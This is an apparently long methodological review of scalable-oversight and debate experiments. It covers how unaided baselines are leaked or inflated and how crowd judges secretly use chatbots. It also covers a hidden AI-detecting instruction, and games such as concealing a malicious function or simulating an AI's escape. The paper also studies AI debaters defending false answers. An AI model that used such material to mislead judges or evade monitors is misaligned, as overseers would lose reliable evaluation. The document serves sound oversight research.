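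This precaution can't work in consultancy, which has only one speaker. A judge who waited a long time for a reply might have suspected a lie. It is unclear whether this happened, and participants could take their turns at any time, so a long wait was often no sign of lying. Any such clue would have raised accuracy in consultancies, making debate's ten-point lead over consultancy an underestimate. Holding every reply until a fixed time would remove the clue.

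Michael and colleagues also let each participant judge only one question per story. A judge who returned to a story would already have seen quotations from it, the assumptions in an earlier question, and the correct answer to that question. The average human debate showed only 3.5% of the story, but a few debates about the same story could together give the judge a useful summary.

A debater's style can also be a clue. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell when it was lying because it lied clumsily. There were only 76 of these sessions, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, an unaided baseline would not reveal the clue, because it appears only in the consultant's arguments. A consultant that lied better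 would remove it.

### Matched statements

Carro and colleagues matched their true and false statements for length and detail, but individual pairs still differ a good deal in length. In a pair about mirror life, the true statement has 46 words and the false one has 26. In a pair about American policy on supersonic flight, the true statement has 16 words and the false one has 27. Across the ten pairs printed in the paper, the true statement is longer about as often as it is shorter, so a judge would gain nothing by always picking the longer one.

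Even with the matching, the true general belief for all ten topics is that the advance has happened or is under way, and the false one is that it hasn't happened or can't. The specific statements follow the same pattern. In the false versions, a fusion experiment fails, a civilian space mission is cancelled and a telescope has yet to confirm a planet. A judge who always chose the statement implying more progress would get nearly all the printed pairs right.

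People evidently didn't use this rule, since they started near chance, and they couldn't learn it because they saw only one debate each. A judge who saw ten pairs with the correct answers would almost certainly notice it. Along with prior knowledge, the rule may also explain part of the models' high starting accuracy. Carro and colleagues could have broken the pattern by including some advances that haven't happened, so that the more cautious statement was sometimes true.

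### Screening 200 items

Suppose researchers have 200 two-option questions, each about a different hidden story. Ten people answer each question with its options but without the story, which is the ordinary unaided condition. Ten others see only the options. Average accuracy is 60% with the question and 57% without it.

The researchers examine every item that at least nine of ten people got right in either test. If everyone were guessing, about 1% of items would reach that mark, or two out of 200 in each test.

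| Nine or more people right | Items | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy with options only | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both tests | 18 | 95% | 94% | Rewrite the options |
| Only with the question | 22 | 94% | 56% | Reword 10 questions, drop 12 items |
| Only without the question | 6 | 60% | 92% | Keep |
| In neither test | 154 | 51% | 51% | Keep |

In 18 items, people could guess the answer from the options alone, so the researchers shorten the correct option or write a more tempting distractor. In another 22, people also needed the question to guess the answer. Ten of these questions contain a hint, such as "Why did the pilot distrust the pirates' beacon?", and the researchers reword them. In the other 12, the answer follows from common sense or from how such stories usually go. The researchers remove these items because they can't fix them without changing what the question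 asks. Six more items were easy only without the question. The researchers can keep them because the judges will always see the question, and these items were no easier than average when people saw it.

This leaves 188 items, of which 28 are partly new. People who have read the stories must check those 28 again, because a more tempting distractor may also be correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur et al.) found this fault among the distractors a model wrote for MMLU-Pro.

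Ten fresh people then answer each of the 188 items with the question and options but no story. They get 53% right on the 160 unchanged items and 57% on the 28 rewritten ones. The new unaided baseline is

(160 × 53% + 28 × 57%) / 188 ≈ 54%

with a sampling error of about 2 points either way for these particular items. After correction for guessing, the share of answers that judges seem to know has fallen from 20% to about 7%.

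The first group scored only 51% on the 160 unchanged items. That score was slightly too low because the researchers had used it to choose the items, which is why the baseline needs fresh judges. The screening also misses moderate leaks. An item that 80% of people would get right has only a 38% chance of being answered correctly by at least nine of ten judges, so several such items probably remain. If the researchers use the new results to drop more items, they will need another group of judges to measure the baseline.

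## Whether judges keep to the limits on time, search and AI help

Clean questions do not help much if judges exceed the time limit for reading the text, look up the answer or ask a chatbot. A compliance check can show whether judges broke these limits, but not whether the limits were tight enough to create a capability gap, because a judge may obey a limit and still find most of the answers.

### Fast readers and keyword search

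An ordinary person could read between a sixth and a third of a QuALITY story in the five minutes that Bowman and colleagues allowed. One participant, apparently a speed-reader, scored 89% within the limit.

Many judges don't try to read the story from start to finish. Pang and colleagues encouraged their timed annotators to skim and to use the browser's find function. This suits questions that need only a sentence or two of context, which people who had read the whole text put at about 19% of the HARD questions and 26% of the others. But a judge still has to pick a telling word to search for and understand the lines around it, since always choosing the option with the largest share of its words in the text scores only 26.6%, barely above chance.

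People get better at answering questions under a time limit with practice. Under the same 45-second limit, annotators' average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last. After correction for guessing, the share of answers they seemed to know rose from 19% to 45%. The questions were probably not getting easier, since the writers earned a bonus for each one that most timed annotators got wrong. A baseline from new judges will therefore be too low for judges who have had weeks of practice.

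Experimenters can make the story harder to search by showing it as images of pages. They can also measure each judge's normal reading time and set the time limit as a share of it, which gives speed-readers less of an advantage.

### Accuracy by time allowed

If judges do badly because they lack time, they should do better with more of it. Medical researchers make a similar check when they compare several doses of a drug. Enough groups have used QuALITY with different limits to allow a rough version of this check, and two of the results come from debate experiments.

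Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowd workers a passage and 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Depending on the condition, the workers had only the passage, the passage and quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, or the passage, the quotations and the writers' arguments. Accuracy was highest with quotations and no arguments. The arguments therefore seem to have added nothing, but the improvement from quotations shows that the judges could benefit from help and that the experiment could detect the benefit.

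The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments, allowed five minutes for each judgment and let judges abstain. The arguments again made no significant difference.

The table includes only the conditions without arguments, and its last column corrects for guessing. The first row comes from Khan and colleagues' judges, who never saw the story.

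| Time with the text | Source | Options | Accuracy | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Khan and colleagues | 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 45 seconds | Pang and colleagues | 4 | 48.2% | 31% |
| 90 seconds | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn study | 2 | 62.5% to 70.2%, by type of question | 25% to 40% |
| 5 minutes | Bowman and colleagues | 4 | 48.6% | 31% |
| 5 minutes, with quotations | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn study | 2 | 81%, leaving out abstentions | 63% |
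| No limit | Pang and colleagues, individual readers | 4 | 91.2% | 88% |

The large difference between the first and last rows suggests that access to the text matters a great deal. The pattern is much less clear in the middle rows, where Bowman and colleagues' participants had more than six times as long as Pang and colleagues' annotators and did no better.

The extra four minutes may still have helped, because the judges and their incentives differed between studies. Pang and colleagues paid a bonus for every correct answer, and their average includes rounds in which the annotators were well practiced. Bowman and colleagues did not directly reward correct answers. Pang and colleagues' annotators seemed to know only 19% of the answers in their first round, so 31% after five minutes looks like an improvement. The questions also differed. Parrish and colleagues kept only the most tempting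 wrong option and dropped questions that had none, so the guessing correction may underestimate what their judges knew.

The 63% is also hard to attribute to time. These judges had quotations, and they were the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32. With quotations and 90 seconds, the crowd workers in the single-turn study got about 73% right, which corresponds to 46% known. Some of the difference between 46% and 63% may be due to the longer limit, but selection and the chance to abstain on difficult questions probably contributed. The judges in the two-turn study had up to five more minutes to make a second judgment after their first. They were right 74.8% of the time both times, counting abstentions as not right.

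In the pilot, judges could look at the passage for up to five minutes, but half stopped within two. Parrish and colleagues then set the five-minute limit for the main experiment to give judges adequate time even for long or difficult questions. Most of these judges were limited by how long they were willing to search, and better pay might change that.

Patience also limited the crowd workers who had 90 seconds. Their median time was 69 seconds when they had only the passage, and those who spent longer on average were no more accurate. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. Someone who searched carefully and got 65% right averaged 41 cents a question, and someone who guessed immediately averaged 35 cents, so workers had little reason to use the last 20 seconds. Most probably did make an effort, though, because Parrish and colleagues included easy questions to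 catch people who weren't trying and removed few workers for failing them.

Experimenters can do a better dose-response check by randomly assigning similar judges to several time limits and giving them all the same questions and options. They also need one group with no access to the text and another with unlimited time. If the planned limit works, judges under it will score well below those with unlimited time. If the two groups' scores are close, the limit isn't binding. If judges with unlimited time still score near chance, they may not be trying or the questions may be faulty. Experimenters need nearly 400 independent answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%.

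### Clocks and reopened tasks

Automatic submission prevents judges from working past the time limit. Pang and colleagues' page hid the passage for the last five seconds and then submitted the answer. In the single-turn debate study, everything except the question and its options disappeared after 90 seconds, and judges had another 30 seconds to choose. Bowman and colleagues' page submitted whichever option the participant had selected when the five minutes ran out.

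They also started the clock as soon as a participant opened the task, so the five minutes included reading the question. The other two groups let people read the question and options for as long as they liked before starting the timer. Slow readers then don't use up their time with the story on the question, but judges also have time to look for the story online, and an unusual character name in the question may be enough to find it.

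Experimenters need a rule for scoring late answers. Pang and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong, as did Parrish and colleagues. If judges guess on a two-option test and run out of time on 10% of questions, they will score 45% instead of 50%, and the restriction will look slightly more effective than it is. Reporting missing answers separately avoids this.

A judge can easily defeat a countdown that runs only in the browser by disabling the script or reloading the page to restart it. A server-side clock is safer because the experimenter's computer records when it sent the text and when it received the answer, and can reject late answers. Slow internet connections add a few seconds to the recorded time, so a 45-second limit needs a small allowance to avoid rejecting answers submitted on time.

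If the countdown restarts whenever a task is opened, a judge can read for five minutes, close the task without answering and reopen it for another five. The simplest solution is for the server to store when each judge first opened each story and continue the same countdown if the judge returns. The log should record every opening, because six reloads are probably not an accident, though one may be. These measures don't stop someone from using a second account to read the story in advance.

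Even a perfect clock can't stop a judge from copying the story into a chatbot, which can read it and answer within seconds.

### How often people use AI when they shouldn't

Most experimenters simply tell judges not to use outside help. Bowman and colleagues did this, which was reasonable with ten paid participants who sent them pages of comments on the work. Such an instruction is weaker evidence of compliance when the judges are hundreds of anonymous crowd workers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model after being explicitly asked not to.

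Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied AI use among 250 people who took a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recruited some through Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, and the others through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. With no measures to prevent it, 8% of the Prolific group and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group appeared to use AI. The Mechanical Turk figure may not reflect the decisions of 49 separate people, since about 41% of that group had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

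Asking people on Prolific not to use AI may have reduced its use, which was 8% without the request and zero with it. With 50 people in each group, that is a difference of four people, which wasn't statistically significant. Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for respondents on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 83.7%, because their main method of detecting AI use relied on pasting. Useless responses, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence, replaced some of the AI use and made up 29.4% of all responses. The page recorded no keystrokes for 13.7% of respondents, probably because they had altered or disabled its script, and anyone who can do that can also stop a countdown in the browser.

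Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had used crowd workers to collect written answers, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The share was higher, at 60%, among those with more than five years of experience. These figures count only researchers who noticed AI use, so they are little help in estimating how many workers used it. Of those 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.

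The rates for written answers may not carry over to judges who only click on one of two options. Help saves less effort on a click than on a written answer, but the bonus for a correct answer gives judges another reason to seek it. The QuALITY baselines also date from 2021 and 2022, when few crowd workers had a capable chatbot, so an experimenter who repeats the procedure today can't assume the same compliance.

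### What the checks catch and miss

Outside help is harder to detect when judges answer by clicking than in a survey with written answers, because they paste no text. Asking judges for a one-sentence reason with each choice would give researchers some text to examine.

| Check | Detects | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke and paste log | Copying questions out, pasting text in, text that appears without typing | Photos of the screen, retyped answers | People who look up a word or write in another program |
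| Focus log, which records when a judge leaves the page | Visits to other tabs and windows | A phone or second computer | People who check a message |
| Written screening question | Judges who give the whole task to a chatbot | Judges who ask for help only with hard questions | People who write long or formal answers |
| Hidden instruction that only software should read | Software that reads or copies all the text on a page | Screenshots, software that ignores the instruction | Blind people who use screen readers |
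| Supervised session | Other windows and visible devices | Help outside the camera's view | People who look away to think |

A single copy or paste is weak evidence of AI use, since about 31% of Xu and Malkin's respondents did one or the other at least once. The researchers therefore flagged people who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, who had pasted something for every written question, or who admitted to using AI. Excluding the group that couldn't paste, this flagged 46 of 199 people. Only 19 of the 46 had admitted to using AI, and none of those 19 were on Prolific. Nobody knows how many of the 46 used AI, so the accuracy of other checks measured against this list is only approximate.

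Focus logs did poorly at detecting AI use. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left the page at least as many times as there were written questions. They report that this was 79.9% accurate, but flagging nobody would have been 76.9% accurate. Their figures imply that the rule caught 24 of the 46 suspected users and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 153 people. If those error rates held in a group where only 8% used AI, nearly three quarters of the people flagged would not have used it.

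Speed is another doubtful sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-generated answers, 28 named unusually fast completion as a clue. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users were slower, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Fast answers may be better evidence of careless clicking than of AI use.

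Screening questions work best when people and chatbots tend to answer differently. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other participants. The question therefore missed 30 suspected users and probably flagged one person who had not used a chatbot. Ordinary attention checks such as "select the third option" don't help, because a chatbot can follow them as well as a person can.

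Different checks also catch different people. In a study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text telling AI software to mention a particular word. Sixteen participants used the word, but only two of them scored low on an automated bot test. The study also blocked pasting, yet several participants who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

AI agents that control a browser are a newer problem. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three of them in 270 runs of their survey. Google's Gemini always refused to complete it, and Anthropic's Claude refused in all 30 runs of the version with a request not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version in seven of 30 runs, though it never promised not to use AI. When Claude completed a survey, it entered text without generating keyboard events, which is suspicious in a written answer but normal in a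 task that requires only clicking. Newer agents, or people who write better prompts, may be harder to stop.

Supervision is more reliable, at least against casual misuse. Before their main study, Xu and Malkin tested 88 student volunteers in person and saw none of them browse other websites, which was common among online participants. Experimenters can approximate in-person supervision with a video call, a recorded screen or a locked browser like those some universities use for exams. These measures cost more and intrude on privacy. They may also make judges try harder, so the aided and unaided groups need the same supervision.

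If supervising every unaided judge is too expensive, experimenters can supervise a random subset. If the supervised judges score 51% and the unsupervised ones 62% on the same questions, the unsupervised baseline is suspect. Experimenters don't have to decide which individuals cheated, but the comparison needs several hundred answers in each group.

### Letting judges search

Experimenters can also choose questions that remain hard even with help, instead of enforcing limits on judges. GPQA's non-experts, for example, could search the web freely and still scored only 34%. If the baseline allows search, a judge who searches isn't breaking any rule, and real supervisors would have the web too.

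Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so it is hard to let judges search the web without also letting them use AI. Questions that were hard to answer with web search a few years ago may no longer be hard, so they have to be tested again with the search tools that judges will actually use.

Hiding an unpublished story from judges should prevent them from looking up the answer with a search engine or chatbot, since neither has access to the text. A time limit offers less protection because the judge has the text and can give it to a chatbot. If the restriction is a lack of expertise, a chatbot may be able to answer from the question alone. Even when the story is hidden, a judge in the aided condition can paste the debate transcript into a chatbot and ask which side is right, and the experimenter will then attribute the chatbot's judgment to debate.

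Searching can also change how judges respond to help. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias*, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also had research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. They may have searched mainly for evidence that supported the model.

Search can therefore leave a restricted judge's accuracy near chance while replacing ignorance with confident mistakes, which are harder for a debate to correct. Experimenters who allow search should ask judges for an answer and a probability both before and after the search.

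*Confirmation bias* also includes a new analysis of Bowman and colleagues' data. On MMLU questions, people with the assistant were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with it. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that talking longer did any harm. The paper suggests that some of the assistant's benefit came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting its answers to the rest. That strategy would work just as well for a judge who was supposed to work alone but consulted an assistant anyway.

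### How a few chatbot users raise the baseline

Suppose restricted judges guess on two-option questions and score 50%. A share *c* of them secretly ask an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and always accept its answer. The unaided baseline is then

(1 − c) × 50% + c × 90% = 50% + 40c

where 40c is in percentage points. If 20% of judges use the assistant, the baseline is 58%.

The effect on the measured gain depends on which judges use the assistant. Suppose a debate raises the score of judges who don't use it from 50% to 75%, a true gain of 25 points, and judges who use it score 90% whether or not they see a debate. The table shows the measured gain if the same share of judges uses the assistant in both conditions, and if only judges who don't see a debate use it.

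| Judges using the assistant | Unaided baseline | Share of answers apparently known | Measured gain, use in both conditions | Measured gain, use only without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 8% | 53% | 6% | 23 points | 22 points |
| 20% | 58% | 16% | 20 points | 17 points |
| 50% | 70% | 40% | 12.5 points | 5 points |
| 84% | 84% | 67% | 4 points | −9 points |

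The rows for 8% and 84% match the rates that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. At the higher rate, a debate that works well could appear to do nothing or even cause harm. If judges instead use the assistant only when they have a debate transcript to paste into it, the measured gain is too large. It would be 28 points if 20% of judges did this.

A small amount of cheating is hard to detect from the average score. With 200 independent answers, the 95% interval around 50% is about 7 points either way, so roughly 17% of judges could use the assistant before the expected baseline left that range. A group full of AI users could also score close to 50%. Only 67.4% of Xu and Malkin's suspected users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check that chatbots answer easily, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. The researchers suspect that some of the suspected users used AI for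 the written questions and clicked carelessly on the others.

Individual scores are more informative than the average if each judge answers enough questions. On 20 questions, an honest guesser has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, while someone who always follows the assistant has a 99% chance. Two separate clusters of scores would suggest outside help, although a few very fast readers could produce the same pattern on a timed task. Judges who ask for help only occasionally are much harder to detect. A judge who consults the assistant on a third of the questions and guesses on the rest has an expected score of 63% and only about a one in five chance of getting 15 or more right.

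## Which ability the restriction removes

A restriction may create a gap in the wrong ability even when judges keep to every limit and all the scores fall in the right order. Hiding a story deprives judges only of the plot facts, whereas future supervisors may be unable to follow the reasoning.

### What a quotation can fix

A debater can close an information gap by quoting the text the judge can't see. If the question is why a pilot in a story turned back, one quoted sentence may answer it. A reasoning gap is harder to close. A judge looking at a flawed proof already has every line, and a debater can point to the line that doesn't follow, but the judge still has to understand why it doesn't.

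Hidden-text experiments also make quotations unusually trustworthy, because software checks that the quoted words appear in the text. Outside formal proofs and runnable code, no comparable tool exists for checking a step in an argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think that relying on verified quotations may therefore be unrealistic. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, quotations worked well even without arguments, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues take as a sign that the quotations helped judges on QuALITY more than the arguments did.

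### Debate with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, with two answer options per question. The debaters had a text hidden from the judge in three sets: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA in which the debaters saw an expert's explanation of the right answer. Judge and debaters had the same material in five other sets: ordinary GPQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and PrOntoQA (logic puzzles). In the ninth set, which combined text with images, the judge also saw everything the debaters saw.

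Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. Four models acted as judges, and each also answered the questions directly, without a debate or the hidden text. The table compares debate with these direct answers on the eight text-only sets.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
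| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap unless a text was hidden. When nothing was hidden from the judges in the middle rows, debate had a small advantage or none. On the questions with images, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, debate made no significant difference.

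On the hidden-text questions, every judge did best when it could read the text. Giving a judge the text doesn't improve its reasoning, so this shows fairly directly that the restriction removed information.

The two columns differ in more than the kind of gap. Judges who can't see a text usually start with lower accuracy, which leaves debate more room to help, and the question sets cover different subjects. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions, which would make judging a debate an unfamiliar task.

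Their review of mistakes gives clearer evidence of a reasoning gap. They read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 about logic puzzles and 12 about TruthfulQA questions. In 11 of the 12 puzzle debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. Only one of the 24 debates was impossible to judge without outside information.

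### Reasons for and against hiding a text

Hiding a text is still the cleanest way to create a gap. Without the text, an unaided judge can score close to chance, and experimenters can measure the ceiling by giving the text to the same judge. The setup is also somewhat realistic, since a person supervising a system that has read thousands of documents will depend on it to point out the important ones. A method that can't convey one fact from a story to an attentive judge is also unlikely to do better with a difficult proof.

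The main objection to removing only one ability is that future systems will probably surpass their supervisors in many abilities at once. Bowman and colleagues consider systems that may outperform us on "most skills relevant to the task at hand". Kenton and colleagues expect the differences to include mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and argue that experiments should cover several of these.

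A second objection is that a judge who follows a debate about a hidden text sees more information than the baseline judge, who answers alone (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*). Almost any procedure that reveals parts of the text could therefore beat the baseline, even if it doesn't make dishonest arguments easier to catch. Experimenters can separate the effect of seeing more text from the effect of the arguments by giving another group of judges the same quotations without the arguments, as Parrish and colleagues did.

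### Solving a problem and judging an answer

Experimenters can use a weaker model as the judge instead of hiding text from the judge, but they then have to decide what "weaker" means. A model that often fails to solve a problem may still be good at recognising a wrong solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures both abilities in five pairs of models.

In each pair, the stronger model proposes a solution to a programming problem or to a grid puzzle from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The same model, acting as critic, then agrees or disagrees with the solution. Proposer and critic argue for their positions, and the weaker model, acting as judge, labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge always sees the full problem and solution. Neither role requires the model to argue against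 its own assessment, so consultancy is a stronger baseline for debate here than in experiments where the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that were right, and recall is the share of the cases deserving the label that received it. Then

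F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". Suppose that 74% of the proposed solutions are right. A judge who calls every solution correct is 74% accurate, but has an F1 of 85% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect", so the macro-F1 is about 43%. A judge who flips a coin gets about 47%. The chance level therefore changes with the share of right solutions, and 50% is not a safe reference point.

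In the table, the first two percentages show how often each model solves the problems alone. The last column gives the gain in macro-F1 from replacing consultancy with debate.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Debater's lead | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 points | 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) |
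| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 points | 14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 points | 15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 points | 1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 points | −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Every debater was better than its judge at solving the problems, so all five pairs would pass a check based on solving, but debate clearly helped in only three. Among the code pairs, debate helped by far the most where the debater's lead in solving was smallest, and it produced no gain in the pair with the largest lead.

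The critic's lead over the judge in labelling solutions fits the results much better. The researchers measured this lead by comparing the critic's agree-or-disagree decisions with the labels the judge gave after seeing only the problem and the solution. The critic had essentially no lead in the last two pairs, where it was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair. In all three successful pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic. In the first pair, the judge's macro-F1 was 66.1% alone and 84.6% after the critic's opening statement, which implies that the critic began with a lead of roughly 15 to 20 points.

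The critic's opening statement produced essentially all of the gain, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. In two of the pairs, judges improved mainly by rejecting more wrong solutions. Opus 4.5 instead rejected too many correct solutions when working alone, and the critic helped mostly by persuading it to accept them.

A better critic helps only if the judge pays proper attention to it. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the solution itself. In the three successful pairs, judges had done this in 91% to 100% of the full debates. The gpt-oss judge did it in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These judges tended to summarise what the critic had said. Both pairs had a critic with no useful lead and a judge that checked less, so it is unclear which failure mattered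 more.

The researchers call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis within their five pairs and warn against treating it as an established law. Both puzzle pairs succeeded and both failures were on code, so part of the pattern could come from the task or from general differences between models. The two null results make gains above roughly 3 to 5 points unlikely but don't rule out smaller ones.

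### Changing only the judge

The researchers also kept the solutions and arguments from the first pair and replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Changing only the judge gives stronger evidence than comparing unrelated pairs. The judge's macro-F1 without a critic rose from 66.1% to 80.1%, while its score after a debate barely changed. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate still helped a little when the judge and debaters had the same solving ability, presumably because a model assigned to criticise a solution notices some errors that it misses as a judge.

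The judge's instructions also affected its score. The original prompt told the judge, among other things, to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. With a shorter prompt, the 35B judge's score without a critic rose to 74.6%, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more robust estimate. More than 8 points of the judge's apparent weakness therefore came from its instructions. An experimenter could accidentally create a gap this way and attribute it to the model.

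Experimenters should therefore measure the gap on the same kind of judgment the judge will make in the experiment. If the judge will label solutions, the judge and the critic should first label the same solutions separately, using the experiment's prompts. If the judge will choose between two answers, the judge and the debater should each make that choice without a debate. This second test is only an approximation, because the measure in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* doesn't fully apply to debates with assigned positions, where a debater may have to argue against what it believes and its skill at doing so also matters. Having the debater model judge some finished debates between other copies of itself would show whether it is also better than the judge at weighing arguments.

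### Leaderboards as evidence of a gap

Carro and colleagues compared their debater with the model judges using two leaderboards, LiveBench and Chatbot Arena. LiveBench is a collection of regularly updated tests, and Chatbot Arena rates models by asking people which of two replies they prefer.

The researchers argue that general rankings capture many abilities at once, including persuasion, while a hidden text or a tool creates a gap in only one. They chose not to report how accurately the debater could answer the questions itself, because a debater assigned the false statement needs other skills, such as inventing supporting evidence and arguing consistently against its own knowledge. They also count each judge's accuracy before the debate as evidence of a gap.

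The point about persuasion is a good one, because two models with equal knowledge could differ greatly in how well they defend a falsehood, and an accuracy score would miss this. But that is a reason to report other measures alongside accuracy, not to leave accuracy out. Asking the debater to choose between the statements in each of the 100 pairs would have taken very little work, and would have shown how much it knew that each judge did not. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap was narrow for the large commercial models, and that this may partly explain the mixed results.

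Their own data also show that a model can be fairly good at answering questions but poor at evaluating two competing arguments. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% before the debate to 47.5% afterwards. A test of its factual knowledge would have made it look like a fairly capable judge.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debater is intermediate, and they see the same pattern in Kenton and colleagues' results. On this reading, Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater to benefit, and the small open models may have been too weak. However, GPT-5.2 started with almost the same accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4 and improved significantly, so closeness to the debater on these questions can't explain the difference between them. Human judges also improved, though their gap was presumably the largest. Carro and colleagues call the explanation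 tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

### A calculator for one side

Sudhir and colleagues created a gap by withholding a calculator from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. They used 100 GSM8K problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. Larger models argued for the solutions, and some of them had a calculator.

The calculator gave those models an advantage in arithmetic, but the judge's task depended mostly on spotting conceptual errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the wrong solutions, with instructions to favour such errors because models with calculators would be unlikely to add two numbers wrongly. One suggested error was to confuse "4 more than last time" with "last time was 4 more", which a calculator doesn't help a judge notice. Most of the gap probably came from the judge being a weaker model.

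The judge's score alone was also high. Sudhir and colleagues measure how much a method rewards honesty, using what they call the agent score difference. With the scoring rule they used for their results, it simplifies to

agent score difference = 2 × (p_true − p_false)

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the right answer after a model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after a model argues for that. The possible values run from −2 to 2. A judge who hears no argument has only one set of beliefs, so p_false is 1 − p_true. The unaided score of 1.235 therefore means that GPT-4o-mini gave the right answer a probability of about 81% on average. The same calculation gives 85% to 86% for debates in which both sides spoke at the same time. Debate had little room to improve on the judge's own work.

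A simple check is to give the judge the calculator and repeat the unaided test. If its score doesn't rise, the missing tool was not a meaningful restriction. If the wrong solutions contain arithmetic errors, the score probably would rise, but a debater could then close most of the gap by reporting the calculator's output, much as a debater with a hidden story can quote from it. Tools such as code execution or web search could create more interesting gaps if the judge needs more than one copied result.

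### Ratings from games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap with four games between an overseer and an adversary. In one, the adversary inserts a hidden malicious function into a program and the overseer tries to find it. Another is debate, with the judge as overseer and the debaters as adversaries. The other two are the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer, and a simulation of an AI system trying to escape from a company.

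Every model received two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as adversary. These are Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which an overseer with rating E_G beats an adversary with rating E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind should win about 9% of the time. Separate ratings matter because a model may be much better at hiding a malicious function than at finding one.

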